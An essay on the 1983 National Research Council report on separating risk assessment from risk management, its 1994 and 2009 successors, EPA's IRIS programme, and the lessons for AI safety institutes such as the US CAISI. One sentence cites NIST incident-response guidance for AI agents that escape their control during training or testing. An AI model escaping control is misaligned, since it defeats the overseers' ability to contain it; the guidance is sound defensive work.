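# The 1983 "Red Book" on separating risk assessment from risk management, and its use in arguments about AI safety institutes

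## What the 1983 report distinguished, and why it rejected a separate assessment body

The Red Book is the common name of *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report on how United States agencies judge the danger of toxic chemicals. It was published by the National Research Council, the arm of the US National Academies that advises the federal government. The report addressed whether the people who estimate a risk should work in a different organisation from the people who decide what to do about it. It concluded that agencies should keep the two tasks clearly distinct, but advised against moving the estimating out of the agencies. The report comes up in debates about AI safety institutes because they raise a newer version of the same question. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and usually have no power to regulate them. A later Council committee,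 in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), credited the 1983 group with the first systematic definitions in the field.

### The disputes over chemicals

Older rules on toxic chemicals dealt mainly with poisoning. Toxicologists found the largest dose that had no observed effect in animals, then applied a safety factor to set an allowable exposure. During the 1970s Congress passed many health and environmental laws, and agencies turned to cancer, for which nobody could demonstrate a harmless dose other than zero. Direct evidence from people was also scarce. By the National Research Council committee's count, research had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to human cancer, while some 1,500 substances had reportedly caused cancer in animals. Laboratories had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known chemicals.

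Decisions that rested on such evidence led to bitter fights. The health evidence on asbestos was clear, but people still fought over controlling it. Congress passed a special law to keep saccharin, an artificial sweetener, on the market. In early 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a foam insulation that contained formaldehyde. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had the same expert panel's findings but declined to regulate.

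Critics suspected that regulators skewed the science to suit decisions they already favoured. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fed that suspicion in 1979, when word of its planned action against nitrite, a food preservative, went out before its scientists had evaluated the critical toxicity data. Several reformers wanted to take the science away from regulators altogether. Representative William Wampler's bill, H.R. 638, would have set up a National Science Council of 15 full-time scientists, whose findings on disputed questions would have bound the agencies. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, preferred a part-time panel under the National Academy of Sciences. Agencies would have had to presume the panel's findings valid but could have rebutted them.

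Congress ordered the study, and the FDA paid for it. A committee of 14, including university scientists, a lawyer, a union health specialist and a chemical company's representative, worked on it from October 1981 to January 1983. Congress asked whether agencies should separate the analytic work of assessing risks from the regulatory work of making policy, whether a single organisation could assess risks for all the regulatory agencies, and whether uniform guidelines for all of them were feasible.

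### Assessment, management and the policy in between

The committee found no standard vocabulary, so it defined its own terms. Risk assessment, in the National Academies summary of the report, is "the use of the factual base to define the health effects of exposure" to hazardous materials and situations. An assessment may be expressed in words or numbers, and it includes a description of how uncertain the result is. Risk management is the process of weighing policy alternatives and choosing a regulatory action. It considers the assessment together with engineering data and social, economic and political concerns, and it requires judging how much risk is acceptable and how much cost is reasonable.

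An assessment has up to four steps:

- **Hazard identification**: assessors determine whether a chemical causes a particular harm at all. They draw on studies of exposed people, animal experiments, short laboratory tests and the chemical's likeness to known carcinogens.
- **Dose-response assessment**: they relate the size of the dose to the probability of the harm. This usually means extrapolating from high doses to low ones, and from animals to humans.
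- **Exposure assessment**: they measure or estimate how much of the substance people take in, how often and for how long, with or without controls.
- **Risk characterization**: they combine exposure with dose-response to estimate the harm in the population, and describe the uncertainty that has built up along the way.

A risk assessment sometimes stops after hazard identification. The Delaney clause in US food law, for instance, forbade any food or colour additive that induces cancer, however small the risk.

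At each step, assessors must make inferences where the evidence runs out, and a single inference can greatly change the estimated risk. In an invented example, a dose of 100 units causes 10% extra tumours in laboratory animals, people receive 0.1 units, and people and animals respond alike. On a linear model, a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk, or 100 extra cases per million people. On a quadratic model, the risk falls with the square of the dose, to a millionth of 10%, or 0.1 extra cases per million. A model with a threshold at 1 unit gives no extra cases.

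| Model (invented example) | Extra tumours at 100 units | Extra tumours at 50 units | Extra cases per million people at 0.1 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 5% | 100 |
| Quadratic | 10% | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| Threshold at 1 unit, straight line above it | 10% | 4.95% | 0 |

All three models fit the result at 100 units perfectly. Adding a second test at half the dose, as was common practice at the time, would hardly help to distinguish them. In a group of fifty animals, the linear model predicts 2.5 extra animals with tumours and the quadratic model 1.25, a difference too small to tell from chance. The test could not distinguish the linear model from the threshold model at all.

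Real chemicals pose the same problem. In *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the report's first chapter, the committee cited an earlier study that used three models to estimate the dose of a nitrosamine that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold spread. Larger experiments did not solve the problem. The largest animal study on record used 24,000 animals, and its design allowed it to find only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%, whereas regulators often worried about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The committee thought that most specialists would reject, on biological grounds, a model in which low doses are disproportionately dangerous, because it is hard to imagine a mechanism for it. It considered thresholds plausible but impossible to confirm at the time.

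An assessor therefore has to choose a model, and may choose the linear one because it is the most protective. That is a policy choice, even though it is made within a scientific assessment. The committee called such choices *risk assessment policy* and distinguished them from risk management policy. In the invented example, an agency follows a risk assessment policy if it uses the linear model for every chemical because it would rather overestimate a risk than miss one. If it switches to the threshold model for this chemical because a large industry depends on the chemical, it is letting risk management influence the assessment. The committee accepted risk assessment policy as unavoidable, but thought that this kind of influence would seriously undermine an assessment's integrity, and that even the suspicion of it would damage the agency's credibility.

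Low-dose extrapolation was one of many such points. The committee listed 25 in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment. One was whether to count benign tumours as evidence of cancer, since some probably turn malignant and some probably do not. Another was how to convert a mouse's dose into a human's, where the choice of method alone could change the estimated risk by a factor of up to 35. A scientist may see such a choice as a matter of informed judgment, while a regulator sees it as a decision about how cautious to be. The committee thought that fact, experience and personal values were often too mixed in these choices to separate.

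Whoever assesses a risk has to choose between the linear and the threshold model, and that choice involves policy. Moving assessment out of the regulatory agencies would therefore move some policy decisions too, although the reformers assumed it would move only the science.

### Two arrangements compared

The committee also looked at how different arrangements had worked in practice, mostly in the 1970s. The third chapter, *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, covers agencies that assessed and regulated risks in one office, agencies with a separate internal assessment unit, and agencies that relied on outside assessors.

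Congress deliberately created the clearest case of assessors working outside the regulatory agency. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 established OSHA, in the Department of Labor, to set workplace standards, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in the health department, to do research and recommend standards to OSHA. Legislators believed that health experts would find the outside setting better suited to science and less exposed to political influence. NIOSH mainly produced criteria documents, each of which described a substance's health effects, discussed engineering controls and recommended a standard.

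Relatively few of these documents led to an OSHA standard. Before 1976 NIOSH chose its subjects with little or no involvement from OSHA, so the two agendas did not match. The committee attributed this partly to the distance between two organisations that answered to different departments. OSHA then hired health scientists and started doing its own assessments, in part because a court had directed it to review the underlying studies itself. After 1976 the arrangement was closer to duplication than to separation. The committee also could not establish whether independence had kept economic considerations out of NIOSH's science. NIOSH had no written guidelines for assessing risk, so it was hard for outsiders to distinguish its scientific judgments from its policy judgments.

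EPA's Carcinogen Assessment Group, founded in 1976, was part of the agency's research office, separate from the offices that drafted regulations. It wrote assessments when those offices asked for them. By October 1982 it had 11 full-time professionals, nine of them with doctorates, and only one person had ever left. It had covered about 150 chemicals. The staff talked to the regulators and knew what they were interested in, but were somewhat insulated from their daily pressures. EPA's Office of Toxic Substances did its own assessments, apparently in part because the group took so long.

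The group also had difficulty with its reviewers. It had revised the guidelines it published in 1976, but many of the changes had never been formally acknowledged, and no single public document contained the current version. When a panel of outside scientists reviewed the group's work on six airborne chemicals in 1980, the panel treated questions such as the use of a single model for low doses as scientific, but the staff thought that a cautious policy already built into the guidelines had settled them.

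NIOSH was outside the regulator and the EPA group was inside it, but readers of either one's assessments could not tell science from policy, largely because neither had made its current rules of inference public. This is fairly good evidence that an assessor's location matters less than what it writes down, though it comes from only two cases, which differed in much besides location. The committee acknowledged similar limits in its whole survey. It had no accepted criteria for judging the agencies and little data, it had left out foreign governments because their institutions were too different, and it called any forecast of a reorganisation's effects "unavoidably judgmental". Its finding that the evidence showed "no clear advantage of one administrative structure over another" therefore reflects a lack of evidence rather than a thorough search that found no difference.

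The formaldehyde panel was the most useful case for considering whether one body should assess risks for all agencies. Its 16 government scientists met three times and reported within about seven months that formaldehyde causes cancer in animals that inhale it. The committee judged the panel a success, but the agencies that received its report made different decisions. They dealt with different exposures under different statutes, and an election had just changed policy direction at two of them. The committee opposed a permanent central body and instead recommended joint assessments of this kind, case by case, when two or more agencies were about to consider the same hazard.

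### Why the committee kept assessment with the regulators

The committee agreed with H.R. 638 and the industry proposal that regulators should distinguish risk assessment from risk management more clearly. It wrote that organisational separation might establish the distinction firmly and might help to keep management considerations from influencing how assessors work. But it doubted that a new organisation would do much for the quality of assessments, because the basic problem was that scientific knowledge of the hazards was sparse and uncertain. Frank Press, chairman of the National Research Council, made this point central to the letter with which he sent the report to the FDA on 1 March 1983. He wrote that the committee recommended no radical changes in organisation because reorganisation would not remedy the lack of data.

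The committee weighed the uncertain benefit of a separate body against several drawbacks. Such a body would be worse at giving an agency timely reports on the subjects it was working on, as the history of NIOSH and OSHA suggested. Communication between assessors and regulators would also suffer. Assessors cannot finish a risk characterization until they know which controls the regulators are considering, because each control implies a different exposure, and new options keep emerging during the work. Regulators need assessors to tell them how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on assumptions. In the invented example, an official is poorly informed if told the figure of 100 cases per million but not that another defensible model gives zero. The reorganisation itself would also cause disruption. Critics of the reform bills added that agencies would lose their scientific competence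 if others did their assessments, but the committee had seen no sign of this in the cases it reviewed.

Most of these drawbacks are practical, and a well-run separate body might limit them, but the objection about policy is harder to answer. Because assessment contains policy choices that science cannot settle, separation "would simply move risk assessment policy into a different organization", which would then have to become politically accountable for it. H.R. 638 would have had a council of scientists make such choices and bind the agencies to them. The committee conceded that organisational separation might sharpen the line between science and policy if an assessment were pure science. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much policy an assessment contains, and the committee had shown that assessments of cancer risks at low doses contain a good deal.

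On balance, the committee judged that transferring risk assessment to an organisation separate from the regulatory agencies was "not appropriate". This judgement applied only to removing risk assessment from the agencies completely, which it expected to have the worst drawbacks. The committee recommended no particular arrangement within an agency, so a unit like EPA's remained acceptable, and it said that the right degree of separation depended on the advantages and drawbacks in each programme.

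### What it recommended instead

The committee made ten proposals in the closing chapter, *Recommendations*. The first was that agencies "establish and maintain a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them. This distinction concerns what people write and how they argue, so one agency, or even one office, can observe it if a reader can see which statements are scientific findings, which are policy judgments made within the assessment, and which are reasons of cost, law or politics for the final decision. Organisational separation concerns who employs whom. The committee's point was that an agency could maintain the conceptual distinction without organisational separation, which did not guarantee it anyway.

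The other proposals largely served that end. The committee recommended that an agency prepare a detailed written assessment before deciding whether to regulate a substance. The assessment would be public, set out the evidence, and show where the assessors had relied on inference. For major decisions, including decisions not to regulate, an independent panel of scientists would review the assessment before the agency announced its plans, because agencies are less open to criticism once they have committed themselves publicly. The panel's criticism would also be written and public. It would not bind the agency, which had to remain responsible for the basis of its actions, but the committee expected that serious criticism would ordinarily lead to a revision.

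The National Academies committee recommended uniform inference guidelines to govern the choice of models and the handling of other gaps in the evidence. An inference guideline specifies in advance the default method for handling a particular kind of gap. If a guideline made the linear model the default, assessors in the invented example would report 100 cases per million unless they could give scientific grounds, based on specific evidence about that chemical, for using another model. Setting the default before anyone knows which chemical it will affect makes it much harder to pick a model to suit the desired decision. An agency might settle into consistent habits without guidelines, but the committee pointed out that outsiders would have no way of knowing what those habits were. Uniform guidelines would not force uniform regulation, because two agencies could accept the same 100 cases per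 million and act differently if their statutes gave different weight to cost.

The committee did want a new body outside the agencies to write the guidelines. It asked Congress to establish a Board on Risk Assessment Methods, made up of volunteer experts who would meet for a day or two each month. The board would review the science, identify scientifically unsupportable inference methods, draft guidelines and study how agencies used them. It would not perform or review assessments of particular chemicals. The agencies would adopt the final guidelines after public comment. Where the board found no option scientifically superior, the agencies would still choose a default, because that choice was one for elected or appointed officials. Committee members disagreed about whether the board should name the option with the most scientific support in such cases. Some wanted it to, as long as it made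 clear that this was its own judgment. Others thought that scientists would then be presenting policy recommendations as scientific expertise.

The committee considered several homes for the board and wanted one outside the government. It settled on the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council, its own parent institutions. Press evidently saw that this might look self-serving. In his letter, he explained that the idea had come strictly from the committee's internal deliberations, and that the Academy would consider afresh any request to set up such a board.

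## How the 1994 and 2009 reports revised the distinction

The Red Book committee wanted agencies to set defaults in advance but left open how cautious those defaults should be. It also gave little guidance on how assessors and regulators should work together on an actual decision. Later committees of the National Research Council addressed the defaults in 1994 and the working relationship in 2009. Both kept the conceptual distinction between assessment and management but found more points at which the two have to be coordinated.

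### Defaults in the 1994 report

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cover 189 listed air pollutants and required polluters to apply the maximum available control technology. The National Academies committee called the role of quantitative risk assessment under the amendments secondary but still important. Congress also wanted an outside review of how the EPA assessed the pollutants' risks, which became *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*. It set up a separate commission for policy questions.

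The EPA's 1986 inference guidelines for cancer made the linear model the default for low doses, and anyone who wanted to use another model had to produce "adequate evidence" that a chemical worked differently. *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, the second part of the National Academies' 1994 report, judged this reasonable and separated the default into two scientific conclusions and a policy judgment. The first conclusion was that the linear model had substantial support and no rival was strong enough to replace it for most carcinogens. The second was that it was more cautious than most plausible rivals. The policy judgment was that the agency should pick a cautious model when it does not know which model is right.

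The committee complained that the EPA had never explained this policy or stated clearly how much evidence would justify departing from a default. Without criteria, officials could abandon the guidelines whenever it suited them, but overly rigid criteria would turn the guidelines into rules and prevent the agency from using new science. In practice, the agency seemed to depart from a default when knowledgeable scientists agreed that the evidence justified it.

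Departing from a default could change a risk estimate a great deal. Formaldehyde caused many nasal cancers in rats that breathed it at 14.3 parts per million. A straight line drawn from that result predicted 37 tumours at 5.6 parts per million and 15 at 2 parts per million, but the experiment found two at the higher dose and none at the lower. Researchers then measured how much formaldehyde reacted with DNA and protein in the nasal tissue of rats, and later of monkeys, whose breathing is closer to that of humans. As these data replaced the default, the upper estimate of lifetime cancer risk at 1 part per million fell from 16,000 cases per million people to 2,800 and then to 330, although the lower bound could have been zero throughout.

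Methylene chloride, a solvent, was a harder case, because the EPA still had to decide how cautious to be even with more biological detail. It cut its estimate from 4.1 to 0.47 cases per million people at one microgram per cubic metre of air, because the metabolic pathway that seemed to cause the tumours was less active in human tissue than in mice. But the EPA had not considered the uncertainty in the new metabolic model's numbers. A 1989 analysis by Portier and Kaplan suggested that an agency wishing to remain cautious should have raised its estimate instead.

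### The dispute over caution

The 1994 committee could not agree on what should guide the choice of defaults. Some members favoured models that were plausible and unlikely to seriously underestimate a risk. Others wanted the EPA to aim for the estimate most likely to be true. The committee printed papers by three of its members to illustrate the disagreement.

Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, argued for caution when the evidence is uncertain. Some errors are then inevitable, and he thought the public would rather spend too much on safety than lose lives by spending too little. He compared the regulator to a traveller who does not know whether there will be a queue at the airport. She allows time for a longer queue than average, because missing the plane is much worse than waiting for it. Finkel added that this preference only determines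 which kind of error to favour once society has decided how to balance lives against money, and does not itself set a price on a life.

Roger McClellan and Warner North replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious defaults but objected to using caution as a test for departing from them. As they read Finkel's proposal, new evidence could displace a default only if the default was no longer plausible or the alternative gave a higher estimate of risk. They thought this would freeze estimates at their most cautious level and discourage research. They also rejected the idea that an assessment should produce one number. If it did, whoever picked the assumptions behind the number would determine regulatory policy, leaving the risk manager little to decide. In their example, a traveller would want to know that the drive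 normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes and a less than 5% chance of taking over an hour.

Finkel was right that an assessor who must give a single figure cannot avoid judging which errors matter, even when the figure is a "best estimate". But McClellan and North's remedy is closer to the Red Book's conceptual distinction, because it lets the manager see the choice and overrule it openly. The committee as a whole moved some way towards them. It recommended that assessors tell the manager about any alternative to a default that is plausible but not strong enough to replace it, and about how that alternative would change the estimate.

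Members of the 1994 committee also disagreed about whether a scientific committee should recommend principles for choosing defaults. Many thought that weighing social values should be left to people the public had chosen, directly or indirectly. Others answered that declining to recommend anything was itself a policy choice. In the end the committee made no recommendation on principles. The 1983 committee had divided over a similar question when it discussed its proposed methods board.

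### Uncertainty, variability and the depth of an assessment

The committee wanted assessors to distinguish *parameter uncertainty* from *model uncertainty*, a distinction that a single estimate conceals. Parameter uncertainty arises when assessors use the right model but do not know its inputs accurately, such as how much of a chemical a factory emits. Model uncertainty arises when they do not know which model is right, such as the linear or the threshold model. Assessors can often quantify parameter uncertainty, but the committee thought that any probability attached to a model would be subjective. It therefore advised the EPA to consider describing important model uncertainties in words as well as numbers.

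*Variability* is a real difference between people, for instance in how much of a chemical they breathe or how sensitive they are to it. It requires an agency to decide whom to protect, which is a separate policy question from how far to guard against being wrong when the risk is uncertain. Finkel pointed out that this means deciding "who merits being safe and who may end up being sorry". An agency that uses an estimate for the average person has already made one such choice.

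The 1994 National Academies committee relied mainly on guidelines to keep risk assessment and risk management apart, as its 1983 predecessor had. But it gave management more say over how much work an assessment required. The EPA would begin with cheap, cautious screening and do more detailed work only where a decision required it, since it had neither the money nor the data to study all 189 pollutants in full.

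*Understanding Risk* (1996), by another National Academies committee, argued that people with a stake in a decision should help frame the assessment from the start. It called this approach analytic-deliberative because it combined technical analysis with discussion among officials, experts and affected people. The case for involving people early is that a technically sound assessment may otherwise leave out the harm they are worried about, and comments on a finished draft come too late to change its subject. The committee wanted assessors to consider ecological and social outcomes as well as health. One of its examples was a four-year project on South Florida, which seemed to have changed the debate there by treating the region's problems as a matter of managing a whole ecosystem. The committee conceded that there were legitimate concerns about whether such a broad process was practical.

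### The 2009 report puts the options first

By the 2000s some of the EPA's risk assessments were taking too long, a problem that better defaults alone could not solve. The assessments of dioxin, formaldehyde and trichloroethylene, a common contaminant of groundwater, had each taken between 10 and 20 years or were likely to. The work on trichloroethylene had begun in the 1980s, and nobody expected a final version before 2010. Regulators went on making decisions in the meantime, and the National Research Council committee observed that no one knew whether those decisions protected health. The causes of the delays included scientific controversy, politics and money, but the committee also blamed the way assessments began.

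The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) proposed that the EPA respond to a sign of possible harm by first asking what options there were for reducing the hazard, and how an assessment could help to compare them. The agency had traditionally started by asking how likely and how serious the harm was. An assessment done without a decision in mind has no obvious stopping point, because there is always another uncertainty to study. Once the options are known, assessors can stop when more detail would no longer affect the choice.

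The committee proposed three phases:

- **Problem formulation and scoping**: managers, assessors and affected people define the problem, list the options, including doing nothing, and decide which assessments they need and by when.
- **Planning and conduct of the assessment**: assessors plan the work, carry out the Red Book's four steps for existing conditions and for each option, and check whether the results help to tell the options apart. If they do not, the work returns to planning.
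- **Risk management**: managers compare the options on risk, cost, feasibility and law, choose one, and explain how the uncertainties influenced them.

The committee made an exception for products that need approval before sale, such as new pesticides. The law already specifies the data and criteria for these products, so the committee saw no need to change the existing arrangement.

The invented chemical from the Red Book's example can show how the order of steps differs. Suppose it is a solvent for cleaning metal parts, and workers receive 0.1 units of it. Under the 1983 scheme, as agencies often applied it, assessors would start with the solvent alone. Using the default linear model, they would report 100 extra cancer cases per million people, and industry would argue for the threshold model, under which there would be none. The dispute could last for years before anyone discussed what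 to do.

Under the 2009 scheme, the agency would first list its options. Suppose that better ventilation would cut exposure to 0.02 units, and that a substitute solvent carries a well-established risk of 30 cases per million.

| Option (invented example) | Extra cases per million, linear model | Extra cases per million, threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100 | 0 |
| Ventilation | 20 | 0 |
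| Substitute solvent | 30 | 30 |

Ventilation is safer than the substitute under both models, so the agency can reject the substitute on health grounds without settling the scientific dispute. But the choice between ventilation and no intervention depends on the model. The manager has to decide whether ventilation is worth its cost given that it may prove unnecessary, and the assessors know which piece of evidence would help.

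Averaging the two models' risk estimates is a common mistake. If experts thought the models equally likely, the average would be 50 cases per million, a figure that neither model gives. The National Research Council committee preferred to state the probability of the high risk, which would favour one option, and the probability of no risk, which would favour another.

The 2009 report differs from the Red Book less in principle than in practice. The Red Book committee had recognised that assessors cannot finish the last step until they know which controls regulators are considering. The 2009 committee thought that people who wanted to shield assessors from the decision had misinterpreted the Red Book. Its main change was to move the discussion of options to the beginning of the process.

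### Protecting the assessment from managers

Bringing managers in earlier gives them more chances to influence the result. The 2009 committee wanted them to help set the questions but insisted that their preferences not affect the calculations. Assessors would still follow guidelines with stated defaults. The committee asked the EPA to define who was responsible for what, to publish the assumptions and judgments behind an assessment, and to document important exchanges between assessors and managers. Independent reviewers would examine selected decisions each year and issue a public report.

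The 2009 report also doubted that isolating analysts from managers had ever provided much protection. A manager who tells the analysts nothing about the options can still order them to "make the risk look smaller (bigger)", and can ask them to study only one preselected control. An open list of options makes that harder. But the new scheme's check on usefulness is a weak point, because a manager who disliked a result could call it unhelpful and send it back. Writing down the criteria for usefulness during planning would help show whether the complaint was genuine.

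The EPA had to apply all of these safeguards to itself. The committee acknowledged that an assessment's integrity depended on "an effective system of governance" within the agency.

### Boyd's criticism

The legal scholar William Boyd, in *De-Risking Environmental Law*, criticises the view that assessment is a technical exercise that comes before any choice about values. The history of the defaults supports him. The linear model partly reflects a decision about which errors are worse, and an estimate for the average person reflects a decision about whom to protect. Choosing which substances to study can also involve values. The National Academies committee of 2009 found that the EPA often left poorly tested chemicals out of its assessments, in effect treating them as harmless.

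The best reply is that the Red Book committee did not consider risk assessment purely scientific. It wrote that "risk assessment must always include policy, as well as science". The committee distinguished between kinds of reasons, so an agency can observe the distinction while openly choosing a cautious model.

This answers the criticism of what the Red Book says better than it answers the criticism of how the book was applied in practice. An official who receives a figure of 100 cases per million can easily take it for a plain fact, especially if it arrives before anyone has discussed options. The 2009 scheme addresses this timing by moving part of the discussion of values earlier. It does not settle how cautious the defaults should be, which the 1994 committee could not agree on.

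### IRIS and the 2026 memo

The EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) put some of these ideas into practice. The agency created it in 1985 as an internal database of toxicity values to help its offices evaluate chemicals consistently. At first, the regulating offices drafted the entries and agency-wide working groups reviewed them. In 1996, the EPA moved the drafting to its research office and added outside peer review and public comment. IRIS scientists handled the first two of the four steps, hazard identification and dose-response assessment, while the regulating offices did most of the work on exposure and risk characterization.

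On 27 April 2026 David Fotouhi, the EPA's deputy administrator, ended this division of labour by giving the regulating offices responsibility for all four steps in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026). He told them to review past actions that had relied on IRIS and consider whether any needed changing. He also ordered a disclaimer for the IRIS website, reminding users that the values cover only two steps and are not necessarily meant as regulatory limits. He did not forbid the use of existing values outright, and the finished assessments were to remain public.

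One of Fotouhi's reasons was that regulating offices had complained of having little or no part in IRIS assessments and then losing time fitting the results to their own statutes. He also thought that IRIS combined so many cautious assumptions that some "safe" levels fell far below what occurs in nature. His example was ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. Critics put its IRIS value at least 10,000 times below levels that occur naturally in the human body. Finally, he argued that assessments contain policy judgments, such as which population matters most and what shape the dose-response curve should have, and that the offices applying each statute should make those judgments.

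Some of these complaints had a basis. IRIS was slow, and the 2009 committee had recorded criticism of its delays and lack of funding. Fotouhi's argument about policy also starts from the Red Book's own premise. The 1983 committee did not object to regulators doing their own assessments, but it wanted those assessments to follow uniform guidelines. A statute may determine whom an office must protect or how cautious it should be, but it cannot change what a chemical does at low doses. If each office chooses its own dose-response curve, readers will find it harder to tell a scientific difference from a regulatory preference. Targ, Leopold and colleagues, lawyers who advise industry, noted in *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* (2026) that the memo created no new methodology and could lead to divergent standards within the agency. They expected a new coordinating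 office to manage the differences.

In *Huge Setback*, a ProPublica news report on the memo, Lerner (2026) wrote that the EPA had purposely kept IRIS apart from the regulating offices to protect its science from industry influence. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for the EPA, chemical companies and environmental groups, told her that polluters could now use the memo to challenge rules they disliked. Lerner also reported that Fotouhi, as a lawyer in private practice, had represented a company that uses ethylene oxide. The EPA's press office replied that he had complied with all ethics obligations, that the memo put nobody at risk, and that any change to a standard would still require a process with public participation.

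When the memo appeared, the EPA had already dismantled most of the programme and eliminated the research office that housed it. ProPublica identified 55 scientists who had worked on recent IRIS assessments, and a source familiar with the programme said that only eight remained there. IRIS staff completed a report on PFNA, a long-lasting industrial chemical, in April 2025, but the EPA had not published it by the time of the memo.

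IRIS's position gave its scientists some distance from the offices that wrote regulations, but little protection from the agency's leaders, who controlled their jobs and the release of their work. Congress had never authorised the programme in statute, so the leaders could dismantle it without a new law. Republican bills to stop the EPA from using IRIS assessments in regulation had not reached a vote. A statute would have made outright closure harder, but unless it also protected staffing and publication, officials could still have moved the scientists elsewhere and held back their reports.

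## Who assesses and who decides in AI oversight today

IRIS scientists knew which EPA offices would turn their toxicity values into rules. AI safety institutes often have no equivalent office to use their findings. When Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, neither country had a regulator for advanced AI models. The arrangements that have developed since can be compared by who has the power to test a model, compel its developer to give access, publish the findings and stop a release.

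### The first institutes

By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or a similar body. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the British, American and Japanese bodies together because they had so much in common. All three were technical government institutions concerned with the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. Their central activity was evaluation, which means giving a model a range of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. An evaluator might check whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The institutes also did research, worked on standards and brought governments and companies together.

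This kind of testing comes closest to what the Red Book calls hazard identification, because it can show that a model is capable of something harmful. To estimate how much harm will follow, an assessor also has to know who will use the model, for what, and how well other defences work.

The British government said in the institute's founding paper that it was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, started with around £100 million and dozens of researchers. Its American counterpart had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

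An institute without regulatory powers depends on companies for access to their models. Companies grant that access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026). Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), and Tabassi had advised the US government's standards agency on AI. Under this arrangement, a developer that expects a bad result can refuse access, and an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that analysts had a similar worry that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

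### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American body has always belonged to the Commerce Department and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST (2024) traced the US AI Safety Institute to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and described its task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, the department also adjusted the center's priorities so that the center could serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

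In autumn 2026 the centre's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the new name does not limit the centre to a more powerful kind of system.

NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the centre no power over companies. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. They are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. How much evidence of a risk the government needs before studying it is partly a policy question, of the kind the 1983 committee called risk assessment policy. The term "demonstrable"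 has left the staff some discretion, though, and in October 2026 they helped write guidance on AI agents that take significant actions without being told to.

The same description gives the centre a role in trade policy. It must represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and assess foreign adversaries' systems and the state of international competition. A government may reasonably want both jobs done, but when one small office does both, readers of its report on a Chinese model may suspect that the commercial aim influenced the findings, much as critics in the Red Book's day suspected regulators of letting policy aims influence their risk assessments.

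The centre relies on agreements with developers to test most leading American models. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, June 2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering testing before and after deployment. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so the centre could test DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2, without asking either Chinese company for access.

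### Money, leadership and publication

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News on 8 November, describes an office in some difficulty. CAISI receives $10 million a year, the same amount as the American institute had in 2024 and about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

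The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has continued to publish guidance. It wrote NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents escape their control during training or testing, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In late November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which sets out draft methods for measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things.

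This kind of guidance has some of the value the Red Book committee saw in inference guidelines, since it lets outsiders see which methods the government considers sound. It cannot replace reports on individual models, because it covers how evaluators should measure a danger, not what they found.

### Closer to the White House

*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 12 October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official said the reason for the move was that poor coordination with the Commerce Department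 had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the White House connection was a recent request for CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

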